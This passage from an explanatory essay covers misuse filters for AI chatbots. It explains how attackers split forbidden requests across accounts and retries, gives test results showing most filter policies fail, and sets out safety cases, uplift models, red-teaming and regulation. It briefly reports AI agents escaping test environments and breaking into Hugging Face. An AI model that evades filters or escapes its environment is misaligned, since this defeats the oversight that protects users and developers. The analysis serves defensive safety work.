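This decline depends on how developers count false alarms. In the formula, a pupil refused five times counts as five errors. If developers instead count the share $f$ of harmless users who never get an answer, the limit is $1 - f/d$ for any number of retries. Sun and colleagues derive both formulas, but their general claim that retries make attacks almost certain to succeed holds only for the first way of counting.

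The filter benefits from the second way of counting only if it refuses every version of a request from every account, and real filters are less consistent than that. If the best version of a request passes 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The attacker also learns from each decision which versions pass, while the filter gets no feedback on whether its blocks were correct. In simulations, a standard learning program given only these decisions reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

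### Ten policies in a test

Sun and colleagues made 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. The tasks need 365 separate pieces of functionality, each acceptable alone. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces ("matched requests") and a large set of unrelated messages. A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated messages.

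The table shows the results with one attempt per piece. The developers set each policy's threshold without access to the test tasks, so some policies exceeded the 1% limit. The new tasks are of types also missing from the training data.

| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new task types | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
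| Word patterns in the request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparison with similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge for clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
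| Judge with a record of what requests provide | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Match with known pieces, plus a record | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces, one record for everyone | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within the limits stopped more than a few per cent of attacks. Better recognition of the requests wouldn't have solved the problem, because most scoring methods could already distinguish requests for the pieces from unrelated messages almost perfectly. None could reliably tell an attacker's request from a matched harmless one.

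The last policy shows this most clearly, because it identifies exactly which piece each request provides. If it keeps one record for all users, it stops every attack, but in a busy service it soon refuses one piece of each task to everybody. If it keeps a separate record for each account, it blocks no harmless requests, but attackers who use new accounts always succeed. A hypothetical policy that could also identify who would combine the answers would stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

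The experiment can't show how often the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. Sun and colleagues rotated the attacker's role among matched requests so that no policy could recognise the attacker by wording. This makes it a fair test of the theorem, but it also builds the central assumption into the data. The harmless requests and the groupings of accounts are also artificial, and the researchers say that public data don't show how real users share answers.

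The 1% limit also matters a great deal because it applies only to people who want the same pieces as an attacker, and such people may be rare. If one harmless request in 1,000 is for these pieces, blocking 22.3% of them affects about 0.02% of all harmless requests, which many developers would accept. But nearly all of these refusals would affect the same specialists, just as the history teacher is affected when a filter mistakes her model essays for cheating.

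### What a service can do outside the theorem

The theorem no longer applies if the service has evidence about users that doesn't come from their requests, or if it limits what they can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several such measures and note that these measures restrict access or privacy.

Reliable identity checks would let a filter keep one record per person instead of one per account. Brown and colleagues suggest checks like those banks make on new customers. The company would then hold people's names together with everything they had asked, including questions about their health or legal troubles. People without documents, or who can't safely give their names, would lose access. Credentials would reduce the loss of privacy if they proved that someone has only one account without revealing who they are. However, two pupils with verified accounts can still each ask for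 half an essay, and one company's records don't cover answers from another company's chatbot.

A service could also charge for new accounts. If an account costs £5 and an attack needs four pieces with up to five attempts each, an attacker who uses a new account for every attempt pays at most £100. This would deter most pupils but not a well-funded group, and a £5 fee is enough to exclude some harmless users. Card payments also reveal who the user is. A waiting period for new accounts or a limit on retries costs no money, but the wait delays honest newcomers, and the limit gives people whom the filter has wrongly refused fewer chances to rephrase.

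Authorisation limits sensitive material to people with a recognised need for it. A school could let verified teachers request model essays, which would also spare the history teacher false alarms. The service then has to collect proof of people's jobs and decide which jobs count. A parent who teaches at home may have the same need but no proof, and a pupil with a teacher's password can get everything the teacher can.

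A service can control how people use its answers without knowing who they are. It can run a program on its own computers and return only the result, so that an attacker never receives the pieces and can't combine them elsewhere. This requires users to upload their data to the service, and they can't adapt the program or run it offline. The method also works much better for programs than for explanations, because anyone who reads an explanation can write it down.

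## How are the claims that cannot be tested argued?

A school may have a proof about its gateway, a measured miss rate and a red-teaming report, and still not know whether to let pupils use the chatbot. This evidence does not show that pupils who try to cheat next year will be no better than the testers at getting past the filter, or that the policy forbids the right things. Developers can argue for such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that engineers have long written safety cases in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

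### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "pupils will get at most ten forbidden essays from the chatbot this year". The developers divide it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keep dividing until they can support each one with evidence or state it as an assumption. They also list defeaters, which are objections that would invalidate a step of the argument if true. For example, "pupils can use the chatbot without logging in" would defeat the sub-claim that the school can suspend repeat offenders.

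A school could argue that its model can't write a passable essay, that a filter would block any essay it wrote, or that the model could write one but never would. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments, so a case for a filter is a control argument.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people with little training cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold. To support it, the developer argues that the assistant can add serious risk in only one way, and that the safeguards keep this risk below the threshold and will stay in place.

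Most of the case concerns whether the tests err on the side of caution. The developer argues, for instance, that the testers are on average more competent than the attackers, have at least the same resources and earn large sums if they succeed. Several other claims are supported only by "expert assessment", including the claims that the test requests represent what attackers would ask and that the numbers in the risk calculation are cautious.

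The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes the steps before such an argument. Developers first state their assumptions, which attackers they have in mind, and what the safeguards must prevent. They then list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute considers it important for outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess it.

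### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

Red-teaming records how many harmful requests each tester has got answered after each hour, but the top claim is about harm. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an "uplift model", which treats safeguards as delays to attackers. Experts estimate how long real attackers would keep trying, and the model combines these estimates with the testers' records to calculate how many attackers would give up before they succeeded.

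Let $a$ be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from each success, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time that attackers will spend, and $p(t)$ the probability that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. The yearly risk is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

The filter changes only $p$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per hour without a filter, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ hours. With the filter they take $E(r)$ hours longer, so

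$$p_{\text{filter}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{no filter}}(r/Q).$$

The uplift is the risk with the filtered chatbot minus the risk with no chatbot at all. (The printed formula for the risk with no chatbot contains the success curve for the unfiltered one. This must be a slip, because no filter could then have a positive uplift.)

Suppose 100 pupils a year try to get an essay from the language model, and each needs five answers. Getting five answers takes half an hour without the filter, and testers needed four hours more with it.

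| Situation | Hours needed | Pupils willing to spend that long | Essays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 2, bought elsewhere |
| Chatbot without filter | 0.5 | 60% | 60 |
| Chatbot with filter | 4.5 | 5% | 5 |

The estimated uplift is three essays a year. The hours come from tests, but the number of attempts, the percentage of pupils who would persist and the two bought essays are judgements. If 15% of the pupils would persist for 4.5 hours, the uplift would be 13 essays a year, and red-teaming cannot show which percentage is right.

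Studies with people could replace some of the judgement. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much AI adds to a user's ability to cause harm. The school could let one group of pupils write with the filtered chatbot and another without it, and have teachers mark the essays without knowing which group wrote them. The school would still have to guess how many pupils will try to cheat. In studies of weapons, researchers can't let participants complete the task.

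The uplift model also relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that developers can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that attackers gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers per day. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered attacks every 24 hours. In the test, it also retrains them as soon as a tester has had three requests answered, so testers can lose a working attack sooner than real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in their example, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

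But an attacker can save the answers. A pupil who finds a working attack on Monday could collect essays for the whole term before the filter changes on Tuesday, because homework questions don't depend on earlier results. A defender of the case may be right that this wouldn't work for a long laboratory project, where later questions do depend on earlier results. Clymer and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

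### A case for the school's filter

The school's top claim could be that pupils will get at most ten forbidden essays this year in conversations of up to 40 turns.

| Sub-claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply passes the output filter, which reads the same history as the model | Proof from the program code | A new feature shows the model's text by another route |
| The filter misses few essays in conversations like those in the test | Random sample of whole conversations | Real conversations are different |
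| Getting past the filter takes longer than nearly all pupils will spend | Red-teaming, plus a judgement about patience | One pupil shares a working attack |
| The testers are at least as capable as the pupils | Argument only | A pupil has unusual skill |
| Untried tactics are no easier than those the testers tried | Argument only | Somebody has a new idea |
| The judge knows what the school means by an essay | Agreement with teachers, then argument | Teachers disagree with each other |
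| The policy covers the cheating that matters | Argument only | Pupils also cheat on lab reports |

The testers don't have to resemble the cheats if they are better at cheating. The school can explain the filter to them, pay them for each success and exclude anyone who would benefit from the chatbot's release. However, higher average ability isn't enough, because one exceptional pupil can share her method with everyone else. Suppose one pupil in 500 could find a reliable attack. A panel of 20 testers with the same range of ability as the pupils would have a 96% chance of including nobody who could find one, while a group of 1,000 pupils would have an 86% chance of including at least one person who could.

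Testers can argue about untried tactics from how the filter works. It reads the complete reply together with the history, so an essay can reach the pupil only in a form the filter doesn't recognise, such as scattered fragments or a code. Testers can work through these forms one by one. They can also estimate the probability that the next successful attack will use a new tactic, using a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 6 of 40 successful attacks each used a tactic that no other attack used, that probability is about 6/40, or 15%. The estimate holds only if the same kind of people keep searching in the same way, and it doesn't show how easy the new tactic will be.

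To check the judge, the school can have teachers label a few hundred of the same replies. But teachers may disagree about whether a detailed outline with a first sentence for every paragraph counts as an essay, and the answer depends on what the school wants pupils to learn. The school can count failures under both a strict and a loose definition. If the top claim holds under both, the school doesn't need to settle the question.

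Whether the policy is adequate depends partly on what the model can do. In Clymer and colleagues' case, experts look at tests of the assistant's abilities and conclude that it can add serious risk in only one way. The school might similarly leave mathematics out of its policy because the chatbot gets most of the homework wrong. This argument fails as soon as the school switches to a model that is better at mathematics, even if the filter stays the same.

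### Which evidence survives a change

The proof about the gateway treats the model and the classifier as unknown functions, so it still holds if the school replaces either one without changing the gateway's code. If the new model accepts a longer history, the filter must also accept a history of that length.

Measured rates apply only to the model, policy and context length that the testers used. A new model gives different replies to the same messages, and a new policy changes which replies count as misses. A longer context gives attackers more room to bury a request in harmless text, a tactic that has made many guard models much less accurate. The measurements can also become outdated even if the system stays the same. If a pupil posts a working attack online, the hours that testers needed to find one no longer indicate how long an attack takes.

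OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models keep hidden from users. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, these figures don't show how often the attackers would succeed against the newer model with the older safeguards.

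A few measured results still hold after a change. If the school lowers the threshold and keeps the same classifier, the filter can't miss more of the conversations in the old test than before. In most other cases the school has to test again, so it helps to note beside each sub-claim which changes would invalidate it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists reasons to retest, including a new option for customers to train the model further and the discovery of new ways around the safeguards.

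### What monitoring adds after release

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers needed a long time to turn answers into harm. An essay takes only half an hour, so the school would have to react on the day an attack began to spread.

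Monitoring can reveal some of the filter's misses. A slower and more accurate classifier can recheck the day's conversations overnight, and teachers can report suspicious homework. But harm that the filter, the second classifier and the teachers all miss leaves no record, so reported misses may fall either because the filter has improved or because attackers have become harder to detect.

The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many attack methods both have missed. Suppose people outside the school report 20 working methods and the overnight classifier finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The classifier found 15 of the outsiders' 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all methods, there are about 40, of which five are on neither list. The estimate leaves out attacks that neither search is able to detect, which might include essays that arrive in fragments. People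 who read a random sample of the unflagged conversations might notice these attacks, but pupils would lose some privacy.

A bug bounty brings in testers the developer would never have hired. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues also buys attacks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. If a £500 prize goes unclaimed, that suggests nobody has found an attack that they would rather report for the money than keep using. A pupil may still have found one but value the essays more than the prize, or be afraid to admit what she did.

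Rapid patching shortens the time an attack keeps working, but only if someone reports it. Each patch also changes the filter, so the old miss rate and false alarm rate no longer strictly apply.

### What companies and regulators ask for

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly rely on such company frameworks.

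In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the company's new processes, along with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Much of this work deals with AI agents that escape from their test environments, as OpenAI's did in July when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

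Developers have published less evidence about filters in long conversations. For example, OpenAI left out the production classifiers when it tested GPT-6 Astra against persistent attackers. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. The company called for tests that examine the model's answers as a conversation develops.

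In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and request corrections. OpenAI has committed to checking at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

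Britain has no comparable law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten critical gaps, including the lack of independent verification and of safety evidence before release. The committee notes that the AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four independent organisations access to its internal models, code and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,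 Sam Altman, had promised. The organisations' first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will add little evidence about the filters on publicly available models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed stricter rules. Anthropic's draft bill would require companies to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. OpenAI suggests that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but it does not specify who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

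### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may collect only evidence in its favour. This happened with a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that those who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

One remedy is to have outsiders argue the opposite. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to work secretly against their developers. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, each against a part the argument depended on. Developers can also publish the objections they haven't answered. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026)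 includes a table of objections, or "defeaters", to an example case. One entry, that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, is marked "Acknowledged, unresolved".

The reviewers of DeepMind's case also object that tests of a model's behaviour alone can't justify a decision where the stakes are very high. The same objection applies to tests of a filter's classifier, which the proof about the gateway doesn't cover. A school can reply that a few missed essays are tolerable, but a developer whose filter guards against weapons can't, and has to rely on other barriers or keep the model from the public.

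*Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds significant limitations in the safety cases that AI researchers have written so far and recommends using established safety engineering methods. OpenAI accepts the comparison with safety engineering but says that aviation's rigour is hard to match because AI systems develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. This difficulty explains why the safety cases are weak, but it does not justify relying on a weak case to release a system.

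Clymer and colleagues defend their uplift model more modestly, calling it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs that they believe is still generally more helpful than no model. The school's calculation supports them to some extent, since it shows that the result depends heavily on pupils' patience, which the school could investigate. But decision-makers may remember "three essays a year" and forget how the number was calculated. Cautious estimates reduce this danger, but Clymer and colleagues note that too much caution raises false alarms and burdens developers needlessly.

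Martino Lena objects that companies themselves choose what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public list of such choices that companies would fill in, without rules on how they should decide. The school could likewise state that it counts only complete essays as failures and that it stopped testing after two weeks. Parents could then object to either decision.
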